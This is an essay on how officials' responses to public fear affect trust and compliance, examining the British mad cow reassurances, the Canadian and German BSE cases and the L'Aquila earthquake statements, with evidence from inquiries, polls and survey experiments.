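# How officials' responses to public fear affect trust, and what follows for governing advanced AI

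## Public fear, official replies, and how trust is measured

Officials often have to speak to frightened people before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Specialists in risk communication, the study and practice of talking to the public about hazards, disagree about what officials should say at such times and how much the wording affects whether the public believes and obeys officials later.

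On Friday 13 November 2026, American authorities stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, in the same week that a Microsoft fault cut off email for millions of workers. A physician assistant queuing for a rental car in Chicago wondered whether it was a cyberattack (ABC News, *Could everything be broken?*, 2026). Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that other people went online to blame an "AI agent doomsday". The aviation authority and Microsoft both said they had seen no sign of malicious activity. A traveller in San Diego said she didn't necessarily believe what the government says. What could an official usefully tell her, and would it change how she responds to the next announcement, when the danger might be real?

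### Kinds of reply

Suppose a factory spills solvent into a river, and people in the next town fear that their tap water will poison them. An official who dismisses the fear tells them that it has no basis, or that they should not feel it: "There is no reason to worry about the water." An official who validates the fear tells them that it is reasonable, whether or not anyone has confirmed the danger: "Anyone who smelled the tap water this morning would hesitate to drink it." An official who explains tells them what the agency knows, what it does not know and what it is doing, with reasons: "We first tested the four wells nearest the spill and found no solvent. We don't yet know about the other five, and the laboratory will have those results at six."

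The official can also say nothing. Drury, Novelli and Stott (2013) note in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* that event stewards and building managers sometimes do this deliberately, telling one another about a fire in code ("Inspector Sands") so that the crowd will not understand. Or the official can act, by closing the wells and handing out bottled water. Residents will draw conclusions from that too, and the deliveries may alarm them more than the smell did.

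Over-reassurance, a statement of safety stronger than the evidence supports, is different from dismissal. "The water is safe" is over-reassuring when only four of nine tests have come back clean and accurate when all nine have, but it doesn't pass judgement on anyone's fear in either case. For example, in early 2020, Chinese health authorities called the spread of the new coronavirus "preventable and controllable" days before the government locked down Wuhan, and South Korea's president said the country had the virus "well under control" a week before a surge in cases, as Quartz recalled in *It's dangerous for governments to claim the coronavirus outbreak is under control*.

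Officials' statements rarely fall into a single type. In August 2003 Jeff Engel, a state epidemiologist in North Carolina, spoke to a newspaper about Eastern equine encephalitis, a rare and dangerous mosquito-borne infection. He explained the risk, saying that the state had documented only 12 or 13 human cases since 1964. He also urged precautions and said "Fear is appropriate", because "here you have a mosquito that can kill". If his listeners trusted him more afterwards, it would be hard to tell which of these statements was the reason.

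### Four situations and two errors

A danger is real or it isn't, and the official treats it as real or doesn't. That gives four situations.

| | Official treats the danger as real | Official does not treat it as real |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Correct warning | Missed event |
| **The danger is not real** | False alarm | Correct reassurance |

A missed event is a danger that arrives without an official warning, and a false alarm is an official warning of a danger that does not arrive. Officials can validate people's fear whether or not they issue a warning and whether or not the danger arrives, since they can call a fear reasonable while doubting the danger.

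When speaking, the official does not know which row of the table applies, and reducing one error generally means accepting more of the other. Suppose a missed event does harm *M*, a false alarm does harm *F*, and the two correct choices do no harm. An official who puts the probability of the danger at *p* should warn whenever *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently whenever *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed event is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 21, a little under 5 per cent. An official who warns at exactly that threshold is acting sensibly, but about twenty in twenty-one of those warnings will be false alarms.

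Trust complicates this because it can change both harms. If people take the next warning less seriously after a false alarm, *F* includes some of the damage from a later disaster, and the threshold for warning should rise. If people stop listening to an agency that failed to warn them, *M* grows and the threshold should fall. Setting a sensible threshold therefore depends partly on measuring how each error changes trust.

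The situations can also be hard to tell apart afterwards. If a warning leads people to protect themselves and nothing happens, it can look exactly like a false alarm. Some dangers also remain uncertain for decades.

### Trust, trustworthiness and compliance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on what an official or institution says or does. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and goodwill that would justify that trust. Compliance is doing what officials ask. Each can easily exist without the others. A man may believe a flood warning but stay at home because he has no car. His neighbour may think the water company dishonest but still boil her water on its advice, because boiling takes little effort.

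A reply that raises trust is not necessarily a good reply, because the agency may not deserve that trust. In *Panic* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke describes a case of public distrust. The US Army, which was destroying its stockpile of chemical weapons, said that none of the chemicals could escape into the environment. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and Army representatives then said that nearby communities had not been in danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. Their distrust looks more like a fair reading of the Army's conduct than a communication problem.

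Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people, for example, to rate from one to seven how much they trust an agency to tell the truth about a spill. They can also ask people to rate the agency's competence or honesty, but these ratings measure perceived trustworthiness, so an agency that is courteous but does poor laboratory work might still score well. Researchers can sometimes measure compliance by counting actions, such as cars leaving a flood zone or vaccine doses given, but more often they ask people what they would do. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour because most respondents can tell which answer sounds responsible, and they can give it without having to find a babysitter or lose a day's pay.

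Even a good measure of trust does not show what caused the result. Clarke thinks that reassurances like the Army's breed distrust, and perhaps they do, but the leaks alone might have produced the same survey answers. Measuring the statement's effect would require knowing how much the same people would have trusted the Army if it had said something else. A poll taken after the statement cannot show that. Adding an earlier poll helps only if nothing else changed in between, which is unlikely in an emergency. Comparing people who heard the statement with people who missed it could also mislead, because people who listen to officials may already trust them more. Engel's mosquito warning raises the same problem. The local Wal-Mart sold out of insect repellent afterwards, which is real behaviour, but nobody knows how much it would have sold if he had given only the case numbers.

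Survey experiments can provide the missing comparison. Researchers write two or more versions of a message, randomly assign each person one to read, and ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in their politics, temperament and prior trust, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to differences between the versions.

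An early study, *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993), describes three experiments using invented news stories about a government agency that did or did not respond to citizens' concerns. In one experiment, by Sandman's account, some 600 adults each read one story about a spill and then rated how serious it was, for example by saying whether they would buy a house in the area. The amount of technical detail in the story made no difference to their ratings. The severity of the spill, which varied by a factor of 100,000 between versions, did affect them, but the relationship between the agency and the neighbourhood affected them more.

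This result is striking, but it supports only limited conclusions. The readers lived nowhere near a spill and answered once, right after reading. Most survey experiments on official messages have at least this limitation. The readers rated the danger, so the experiment did not directly test whether they would later trust the agency or follow its instructions. The versions also differed in the agency's whole relationship with residents, so the result cannot show what effect a single validating sentence would have had.

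### The advice to validate fear

Peter Sandman, the first author of that study, is better known as a consultant to governments and companies. He made the best-known case for validation with Jody Lanard, a risk communication consultant who has advised the World Health Organization. In *Fear of Fear*, Sandman and Lanard (2003) argue that people can generally bear their fear, and bear it better when leaders treat it as legitimate. When leaders treat it as shameful, it is more likely to grow into terror or turn into denial. They therefore prefer "It's natural to be afraid, I'm afraid too" to "there's nothing to be afraid of". They recommend validating even fears that the statistics do not support, partly because a leader who has shown contempt for people's fear will find it harder to explain afterwards why they need not be afraid.

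Lanard told Quartz that officials and experts should aim to leave the public as frightened as they themselves are, no more and no less. *Talking to Frightened (or Miserable) People about COVID-19* (Sandman, 2020) advises officials who are unsure to err on the alarming side. Sandman thinks that officials easily keep their credibility if they later admit that things are not as bad as they feared, damage it if they must say that things are worse than they thought, and lose it if they must say so twice. In the terms used above, he thinks officials lose far more trust from a missed event than from a false alarm. He gives no data for this.

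Officials often do the opposite, and Sandman and Lanard accept that some of their reasons are sound, since officials who raise an alarm do get criticised for it. But they put much of the blame on "panic panic", their term for officials' tendency to believe that the public is panicking or about to panic. Officials who expect panic withhold information and over-reassure. The two consultants suspect that many of these officials are projecting their own anxiety onto the public, a guess based largely on emails their clients sent them after hours.

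Decent evidence shows that people who manage emergencies worry about panic, though it is more mixed than *Fear of Fear* suggests. Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed 448 people in the United Kingdom. Football stewards, students and other members of the public agreed with general statements that crowds panic in emergencies, while police officers and civilian safety professionals neither agreed nor disagreed. All five groups thought that emotion and instinct overcome rational thought in such crowds. Respondents with a more negative view of crowds also tended to favour more coercive and paternalistic ways of managing them. The survey measured opinions, and there has been little research on how such opinions affect conduct. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026) reviewed 21 works on the subject in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*. Fourteen of the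 works discussed panic, but only the British survey had tested whether believers and non-believers prefer different responses.

### How often people panic

Research on the public's behavior is much older and consistently finds that panic is rare in disasters. In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993), the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli drew on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, and on work from some three dozen countries. He concluded that panic, in the sense of wild flight or hysterical breakdown, is "extremely rare if not actually nonexistent" in disasters that strike whole communities. People are frightened, but they look for their relatives and help the injured. Panic flight does happen when people face a sudden threat to life in a small space, think that escape is still possible and see no help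 around them, as may occur in a nightclub fire.

People do not always panic, even in nightclub fires. In 1977, 165 people died trying to escape a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. Clarke recounts that the about 1,200 customers in its main room began by filing calmly towards the exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but few behaved selfishly, and more would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner.

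Clarke admits that nobody has fully surveyed disasters, so there is no statistical estimate of how rare panic is. The finding also depends on a strict definition of panic. Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, point out that people often apply the label "panic" after the event, when it is hard to judge what was reasonable for someone with little information. They add that some evacuations are uncoordinated, with each person acting alone. Still, the evidence seems more than strong enough to undercut one common excuse for silence, that people will stampede if they hear the truth. It tells us much less about slow or invisible dangers such as contaminated food, where the question is what frightened people do over the following months.

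### The costs of alarm

George Gray and David Ropeik, then at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, argued in *Dealing with the Dangers of Fear* (2002) that fear is itself a hazard to health. They were writing after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. Frightened people may drive long distances instead of flying, which is safer, or take antibiotics they do not need, and prolonged stress does physical harm. These harms do not require panic in Quarantelli's sense, so they can occur even where panic is rare. Gray and Ropeik wanted officials to use risk communication to help people keep their fears in proportion to the risks.

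In partial reply, Sandman and Lanard suggest that most people carry a fairly steady amount of fear and move it from one object to another, so a warning mainly redirects it. They note that people who avoided Chinese restaurants during the 2003 SARS outbreak went out for Mexican food instead, and that the wider economy hardly suffered. But substitution is what worried Gray and Ropeik, and driving instead of flying is not as harmless as switching restaurants. Sandman and Lanard call their picture of a reservoir of fear "just a metaphor" and concede that a fearful public may pay less attention to other problems.

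The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Gray and Ropeik's examples are evidence against creating fear where the danger is small. They do not show that dismissing a fear people already have will shrink it, or that validating it will make it grow. If validation calms people, as Sandman and Lanard expect, both sides could recommend it. If it instead confirms to people that there is something to fear, it causes the harms Gray and Ropeik describe, and officials would have to weigh those against any trust they gain.

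Neither side had much direct evidence on this point, because the advice to officials grew mostly out of practice. Sandman wrote on his website, in introducing the 1993 experiments, that his belief in the importance of "outrage" (roughly, everything about a risk that upsets people except its likely harm) came from two decades of consulting and "a scant handful" of empirical studies, most of which he and his colleagues report in the paper on those experiments. Supporters of openness about uncertainty had also promised that it would educate citizens and perhaps raise their respect for agencies, but no one had tested whether it did when Johnson and Slovic (1994) began the work they describe in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*.

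## Mad cow disease in Britain and the reassurance that failed

For several years British ministers told people that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996 they had to announce that it had probably given ten people a fatal brain disease. A public inquiry then spent nearly three years investigating, and its report gives an unusually full account of why officials spoke as they did. The episode's effect on public trust is much harder to establish.

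### From the first sick cattle to March 1996

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. Cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of other cattle. Sheep had long had a similar disease, scrapie, apparently without harm to people who ate them, and officials at first theorized that BSE would not harm people either.

In 1988 the government asked a small group of scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood for advice. They reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers took precautions anyway, banning the contaminated feed in 1988 and, in November 1989, banning the use in human food of the offal most likely to carry the infection, such as brain and spinal cord. In 1990 they set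 up a standing committee of outside experts, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC).

So the government was acting as though the danger might be real, while mostly denying it in public. In May 1990 vets diagnosed a similar disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE could cross between species, and some schools stopped serving beef. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, responded by offering a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of press photographers. The burger's safety depended on whether a slaughterhouse had removed the spinal cord properly, which the photographs could not show. Almost four years later another minister, John Redwood, still told Parliament that beef could be "safely eaten by anyone", including children and hospital patients.

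Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, announced the probable link to the House of Commons on 20 March 1996. According to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, he said that SEAC had studied ten people under 42 with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disease. The pattern of disease was new, and neither the patients' genes nor their medical histories explained it. The committee thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. Dorrell stressed that there was still no scientific proof. He accepted all of the committee's recommendations, promised to publish the evidence and said that SEAC would consider that weekend whether children were at greater risk.

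This was mostly explanation, but Dorrell also offered reassurance. He said the risk from eating beef was now likely to be extremely small, and quoted the chief medical officer, Kenneth Calman, who had written that he would keep eating it. Harriet Harman, replying for the opposition, said the time for "false reassurance" had passed and there must be no more photo-calls of ministers feeding beefburgers to their children. She asked whether Calman would give beef to his young grandchildren. She also said local education authorities had been taking beef off school menus while Dorrell was telling people they could eat it. If she was right, some public bodies had stopped relying on the government's word before the announcement.

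Another Labour MP, Glenda Jackson, asked whether scientists had earlier advised categorically that BSE could not enter the human food chain. Dorrell said they had not. He said the advice had always been that there was no evidence of a link with human disease, and that the government had introduced its controls because there might be one. His account of the advice was fair, but anyone who had listened to Redwood or seen the photographs of Gummer could understandably have missed that the advice left a link possible.

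Over the following days ministers turned to the beef market. On 25 March the agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, told MPs that the most important task after SEAC's new safety measures was to rebuild consumer and market confidence, which he called fragile (Hansard, 1996). A day later the prime minister, John Major, asked for decisions based on proper information, "not on hysteria" (John Major Archive, *PMQT*, 1996). His remark came close to dismissing the public's fear, which his government had given people good reason to feel six days earlier.

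The economic consultants DTZ Pieda estimated that sales of beef products fell by about 40 per cent at first. The European Union banned exports of British beef. The human disease, variant CJD, went on killing people for years. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), from the national surveillance unit in Edinburgh (NCJDRSU), records 3 deaths in 1995, 10 in 1996 and a peak of 28 in 2000. The total was 165 by the end of 2008, including only two deaths that year, and Wikipedia's *Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* gives 178 cases by 2020. Nobody could have promised in 1996 that the number would stay so low, and even in October 2000 the government said it could not give a precise forecast.

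### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The government that took office in 1997 set up an inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, which reported in October 2000. Nick Brown, then agriculture minister, read its main conclusions to the Commons in the *Statement by the Rt. Hon Nick Brown* (2000). The first conclusion about public statements was that the "Government did not lie to the public about BSE." Ministers and officials believed that the risk to humans was remote, so they were "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and that when the announcement came the public "felt that they had been betrayed".

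Officials did not lie about BSE, yet the public felt betrayed. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) traces this to an omission. When officials said that beef was safe, they meant that it was safe as long as slaughterhouses followed the precautions, which existed in case BSE could infect people. Some of their statements left that condition out, so listeners heard both that beef was safe and that BSE could not pass to humans. Officials had grounds only for the first claim. The government did not conceal the growing evidence that BSE did not behave like scrapie, but it never told the public that human infection now looked more likely.

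Suppose a minister had said in 1990: "You can eat beef, because we now remove the parts that could carry the disease. We think it unlikely that people can catch it, but we aren't certain." The advice to shoppers would have been the same as Gummer's. Some would no doubt have bought less beef. But in 1996 his successors could have reported that people had caught the disease, without contradicting what the public remembered hearing.

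Officials left out the uncertainty because they expected the public to misunderstand it or overreact. In a Commons debate in February 2001, Brown said that the government had not trusted the public to understand complex issues of risk and uncertainty, and that its presentation had aimed at, in Phillips's word, "sedation" (Hansard, 2001). Officials did not accept that any other view might be valid, and dissenting scientists tended to be derided. Brown was a Labour minister describing a Conservative government, so he had an interest in the harsher reading, although he told MPs that he was keeping strictly to Phillips's findings. *Health, Hazards and Public Debate* (Dora, 2006), a study of four European countries for the World Health Organization, likewise describes official statements that played down the risk and treated public concern as irrational overreaction.

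This is better evidence for "panic panic" than Sandman and Lanard had, because it comes from an inquiry that took evidence from the participants and did not sell consulting services.

The reassurance also affected people whose behaviour mattered more than the shoppers'. By the inquiry's account, the government had not communicated the possibility of a risk to humans "to those whose job it was to implement and enforce the precautionary measures" either. The widespread belief that BSE did not threaten human life made enforcement less rigorous. A slaughterman who thinks he is removing spinal cord to satisfy a regulation will probably take less care than one who thinks a scrap left on the carcass might kill a child. If SEAC was right about the first ten cases, those patients caught the disease before the offal ban, and franker statements in the 1990s could not have saved them. Such statements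 might have prevented some later infections, because the safety of beef depended on how well the precautions were enforced.

Not everyone accepted the inquiry's verdict. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* noted that the report criticised nearly 30 senior civil servants and eight former ministers but, in a widely held view, let the scientists off very lightly. The complaint is reasonable, because the phrase "most unlikely" originally came from scientists. In the 2001 debate Paul Tyler, a Liberal Democrat MP who had been asking questions about BSE since 1992, said that the answers Parliament received had been misleading, intentionally or not, and that farmers and the families of CJD patients felt "bitterly betrayed".

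Hindsight probably makes the reassurance look worse than it did at the time. If BSE had turned out to be harmless to people, most of the same statements would have been accepted as correct, and the beefburger would be mostly forgotten. Officials would still have claimed more than they knew, which is the fault Phillips identified, but few people would have had reason to notice.

### Whether trust fell

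The inquiry wrote that BSE had also damaged "confidence in government pronouncement about risk", and Dora describes a massive crisis of public confidence after the announcement. Some people certainly felt betrayed, but polls are needed to establish whether the public as a whole trusted the government less afterwards, and whether the earlier reassurance was the reason.

Three years after the announcement, trust in the government was low. Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999) described a survey by the polling company MORI for the Cabinet Office. Most people did not trust the government to tell the truth about matters such as beef on the bone or genetically modified food, and some 54 per cent were concerned about BSE. In July 2002 MORI interviewed 1,547 adults face to face for the University of East Anglia about five other risks. MORI's *Trust In The Government Low*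 reported that between 31 and 35 per cent trusted the government even a little to tell the truth about genetically modified food, climate change and radioactive waste.

Neither poll measured how much people trusted the government before. MORI has a longer series, which its chairman, Robert Worcester, reported in *The government's got a problem; not the Government, the government*, an article written a few months after the East Anglia survey. In 1983, three years before anyone had heard of BSE, 16 per cent of people said they could trust government ministers to tell the truth. The figure was 11 per cent in 1993, 23 per cent in 1998 and 20 per cent when Worcester was writing. On this measure, people trusted ministers more two years after the announcement than three years before it.

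BSE may still have damaged trust. The series as Worcester gives it has no reading near March 1996, and the landslide that brought in a new government in 1997 may have raised the figure and hidden a fall. The question was also about ministers in general. Someone who thought all politicians were liars could still have assumed, until 1996, that nobody in government would let them eat infected meat.

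Only about one person in ten trusted ministers' word in 1993, so the series rules out the idea that BSE turned a trusting public into a distrustful one. It is plausible that BSE damaged trust more narrowly, in official statements about food or about risk, and this is what the inquiry claimed. Testing that claim would take answers to the same question about food safety from before and after the announcement, and neither MORI survey provides them.

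Beef sales might seem a better test, since they record what people did. They are an ambiguous measure of trust, though. Dorrell had just told the country that beef had probably killed people. Someone who stopped buying it that week may have disbelieved his assurance that it was now safe, but had evidently believed the rest of his statement. Many would have stopped even if every minister since 1986 had been scrupulously frank. The sales figures cannot show how many. (Later experiments on false denials try to supply the missing comparison.)

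The American scholar of science policy Sheila Jasanoff offered a different account in a 1997 essay on the scare. She called what happened in 1996 "civic dislocation", meaning a mismatch between what people expected public institutions to do and what those institutions did. People stopped relying on the government for safety and turned to supermarkets, restaurants and their own butchers. McDonald's, for example, stopped using British beef within days of the announcement.

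Jasanoff's account fits an otherwise puzzling result in the 1999 poll. Most respondents did not trust the government about food safety, yet 86 per cent said they had confidence in the food they ate. Their confidence presumably rested on something else, such as a shop, a brand or habit. The poll does not identify the source, so it supports her account only loosely.

### Vaccines and genetically modified food

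Many commentators have blamed BSE for the trouble that British officials had in two later disputes. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested, wrongly, that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might cause autism. Officials correctly said that the vaccine was safe, but by 2003–04 the share of two-year-olds in England who had received it had fallen from about 92 to about 80 per cent. Over the same years officials and scientists failed to persuade much of the public that genetically modified food was safe. People who remembered being told that beef was safe may have discounted these later assurances. If so, the campaign about beef contributed to some parents' refusal of a safe vaccine.

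The evidence that BSE contributed to the fall in MMR uptake is little more than the order of events. Wakefield's claim and the years of press coverage it received could have caused the fall on their own. In the mid-1970s, uptake of the whooping cough vaccine dropped from nearly 80 per cent to about 30 after reports that it caused brain damage. That fall was far steeper than the one for MMR, and it happened a decade before BSE. Some parents in the MMR dispute may well have had BSE in mind, but parents who had decided against the vaccine for other reasons could also cite BSE as a justification, so citing it does not show that it caused their decision.

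The 2002 survey allows a rough check on whether BSE did special damage to trust in what the government said about food. If it had, people should have trusted the government less on genetically modified food than on risks unrelated to food. But only slightly fewer people trusted it to tell the truth about modified food (31 per cent) than about climate change (32 per cent) or radioactive waste (35 per cent). About 300 people answered on each subject, so gaps of that size could easily be chance. On other questions the government did slightly better on modified food. For example, 52 per cent thought it distorted the facts about modified food, against 55 per cent for climate change and 59 per cent for radioactive waste.

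Worcester reasonably concluded that the answers measured confidence in the government's honesty in general. He suspected that any government would have done as badly. The spill-over theory could still hold if BSE lowered trust on every subject, including climate change, but a general fall should have appeared in MORI's long series, where the figures are higher after 1996 than before. The evidence that BSE caused the distrust over MMR and modified food seems weak, although the theory fits what people said at the time and nobody has shown it to be false.

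### The Food Standards Agency

By the time Phillips reported, the government had already created the Food Standards Agency, which began work in 2000. Until then the Ministry of Agriculture had been responsible for both the farming industry and much of food safety, and many people suspected that it put farmers first. The new agency was independent of the ministry, and its main objective was to protect consumers. Brown told the Commons that the agency's board met in public and that it published its advice to ministers. The government also put consumer representatives on scientific advisory committees, and Brown promised to publish the scientific advice behind his own decisions.

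Contrary to the suspicion, Phillips found that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring producers over consumers when it dealt with BSE. He criticised its lack of candour, and an independent body can over-reassure as easily as a ministry if it too expects the public to panic. The open meetings and published advice therefore answer his criticisms more directly than the independence does. If people can read the scientists' "most unlikely, but extremely serious if we are wrong", they will soon challenge a minister who repeats only the first half.

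Independence may also matter to trust because people judge scientists by their employer. In the 2002 survey, 67 per cent of people trusted university scientists on genetically modified food, but only 37 per cent trusted scientists who worked for the government. The gap for climate change was almost as wide. Respondents were judging the employer, since they knew nothing else about the scientists. This suggests that moving experts out of a ministry could help people believe them, though it is unclear whether the public would see a state food agency as more like a university or more like the government. The survey's published findings do not cover the agency.

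Some at the time doubted that the reforms were substantial. David Heath, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Brown why the government had resisted amendments to its freedom of information law that would have given the public a legal right to factual advice. His colleague Robert Maclennan pointed out that a minister's promise of openness lasts only while that minister is in office. In 2001 Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, said that those handling the next farming crisis, foot-and-mouth disease, had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations, and Just Food reported his fear that the 16-volume report was becoming a "£26m doorstop".

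### Canada in 2003

In May 2003 Canada announced that a cow in Alberta had BSE, its first native case. Canadians responded by eating about 5 per cent more beef, as consumption rose from 13.5 to 14.2 kilograms a head. The prime minister, Jean Chrétien, had eaten steak for the cameras, much like the beefburger episode in Britain, so a politician can eat beef in public during a BSE scare without putting people off it.

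Canadian beef consumption may have risen because the authorities disclosed the case promptly and had no long history of denial, or because Canadians already trusted their food inspectors more than the British trusted their ministers. But there are at least three other possible explanations, and the simplest is price. Other countries, above all the United States, closed their borders to Canadian beef, so meat that farmers would have exported had to be sold at home. When a glut lowers prices, people may eat more beef even if they want it no more than before, or somewhat less. If a 10 per cent price cut normally raises beef consumption by 7 per cent, for instance, a cut of about 7.5 per cent would account for the whole Canadian increase.

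Britain also lost its export markets in 1996, yet people there ate less beef, so demand must have fallen. The comparison with Canada is not exact, because the British government also removed older cattle from the food supply, which made the glut smaller. Still, cheap beef seems a better explanation for why Canadian consumption rose than for why it did not collapse.

Canadians also bought beef out of patriotism, to support ranchers whom foreign governments had shut out. But the British had similar motives in 1996, when much of the press and the government treated the European export ban as an insult, and beef sales there still fell.

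The most important difference may be that nobody had died from eating Canadian beef. The one Canadian known to have had variant CJD had lived in Britain. Canada had found only one infected cow, while Britain had found well over 100,000 by 1996. By 2003 people also knew that the human epidemic was much smaller than they had feared. Dorrell was announcing a new and fatal human disease whose extent nobody could estimate. Canadian officials never had to announce anything comparable, so we can infer little from their success about how they would have fared if they had.

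Germany complicates this explanation. It found its first native case in November 2000, after its ministers had long presented German beef as free of BSE. Nobody in Germany had died of variant CJD either, but beef sales fell steeply and two ministers resigned within weeks. This looks more like the British pattern, and is what we would expect if earlier over-reassurance damages trust. But Germany also found its case in the year British deaths from variant CJD peaked, amid alarm across much of Europe. By 2003 those deaths had fallen by about a third. With three countries and at least six differences between them, nobody can say how much of the contrast was due to what officials had told people beforehand.

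## Calming statements before the L'Aquila earthquake

In the early hours of 6 April 2009, an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Six days earlier, an official had said in a broadcast interview that there was no danger. Bereaved families identified the specific words they blamed, and three courts examined whether those words had kept people indoors. By contrast, British ministers made their assurances about beef over several years, and it is hard to tie any one of them to a particular decision.

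### Tremors and radon

L'Aquila stands in one of Italy's most dangerous earthquake zones, and earthquakes largely destroyed it in 1461 and 1703. Small tremors began to shake the area in late 2008. Hall (2011), in *At Fault?*, gives the prosecution's count of 69 tremors in January, 78 in February and 100 in March. Seismologists call a cluster like this, in which no single shock stands out, a swarm. Most swarms die away harmlessly, but this one frightened people and emptied schools. When the ground shook at night, many local families by custom went out to a square or slept in the car in case a stronger shock followed.

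Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes. He had built four detectors for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, and believed that its level changed in the day before an earthquake. The idea is plausible, since rock under strain cracks and may release more gas. But the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), a review that the Italian government requested after the disaster, found that neither radon nor any other warning sign of this kind had yet produced a working method of short-term prediction. Giuliani had published no peer-reviewed paper on radon, and at least two of his predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. The March prediction was for Sulmona, a town well to the south-east, and anyone who had fled from there to L'Aquila would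 have moved closer to the earthquake. The commission found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the main shock.

On the afternoon of 30 March a tremor of magnitude 4.1, the strongest so far, hit L'Aquila. By Giuliani's account, civil protection officials cited him that day for spreading alarm and forbade him to make public statements. According to Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), the regional civil protection office put out a press release saying that it expected no further tremors. This prediction had no better basis than Giuliani's.

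### The meeting and the interview

Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, the state's scientific advisers on disasters, in L'Aquila on 31 March. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) quotes a wiretap in which Bertolaso told a local official beforehand that the meeting would be "more of a media operation", meant to reassure the public. He added that the experts would say a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and so prevented a damaging one.

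The official minutes do not contain this theory. During the meeting, which lasted about an hour, someone asked whether the swarm could lead to an earthquake like that of 1703. Enzo Boschi, president of the national geophysics institute, replied that this was unlikely in the short term but "the possibility cannot be totally excluded". The meeting concluded that a series of small tremors is not a sure precursor of a strong earthquake. Jordan, a Californian seismologist who chaired the international commission, considers this correct but incomplete. It would be equally true if the chance of a strong earthquake were one in a million or one in two.

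But residents heard Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, say in an interview before the meeting that the tremors were normal and posed "no danger". He said scientists kept assuring him that the situation was favourable because energy was being discharged continuously. When the journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. In the terms used here, "no danger" was over-reassurance, and his reply about the wine came close to dismissing people's fear.

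De Bernardinis is a hydraulic engineer, and his lawyer said he had only passed on what the scientists told him. Two of the experts at the meeting later told prosecutors they strongly disagreed with the energy theory. The theory is wrong because small tremors release too little energy. Each whole step of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take nearly 3,000 magnitude 4 tremors to release as much as the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that followed.

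After the meeting, De Bernardinis and one of the scientists, Franco Barberi, took part in a press conference. Crispi notes that De Bernardinis did not correct the interview there. The commission issued no statement, and by Boschi's account nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake. Residents therefore had no easy way to learn that the experts had been more cautious than the official. Even some people at the meeting seem to have missed the experts' caution. Blitz Quotidiano reported that, in the draft minutes, the regional politician responsible for civil protection thanked the experts for statements that would let her reassure the population.

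### The night of 5 April

Two more strong tremors shook the city at 22.48 and 00.39. The main shock came at 3.32 and killed 309 people by the trial court's count. *Mortality in the L'Aquila (Central Italy) Earthquake of 6 April 2009* (Alexander and Magni, 2013) gives the toll as 308.

Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, told Hall that his father had always taken the family outside after a tremor. On the night of the earthquake, Vittorini, his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter discussed whether to do the same. He remembered officials saying that there was no imminent danger and that each shock made a big one less likely, and he persuaded them to stay. Their apartment block collapsed, killing his wife and daughter. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, told prosecutors that his family had gone to the castle grounds after the tremor of 30 March. On 5 April they recalled official reassurances that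 the tremors would get no stronger, and stayed at home. His wife and two daughters died.

The prosecution argued that such families had given up a protective habit because of De Bernardinis. The evening's tremors may have seemed to prove him right, since they were no stronger than the one on 30 March. Crispi explains that, for each victim named in the charges, the courts used witnesses' testimony to assess whether the victim had found the message reassuring, whether the victim had stayed in because of it, and whether someone who had gone out would still have been outside at 3.32.

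The families' testimony deserves weight because they described a change in their own conduct, and many relatives repeated the false idea De Bernardinis had broadcast, that small tremors reduce the danger by releasing energy. But they gave their accounts after a terrible loss, when the interview had become notorious, and people in that position can sincerely overestimate how much a remark influenced them. Some residents may also have already believed that small tremors "let off pressure", since the idea is common.

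The comparison with 30 March is weaker than it looks, because that tremor was a little stronger and came in the afternoon, when going outside is easy. By 5 April residents had also lived through about 300 tremors since New Year, and every night they had spent in a car had turned out to be unnecessary. Some would probably have given up the habit whatever anyone said on television.

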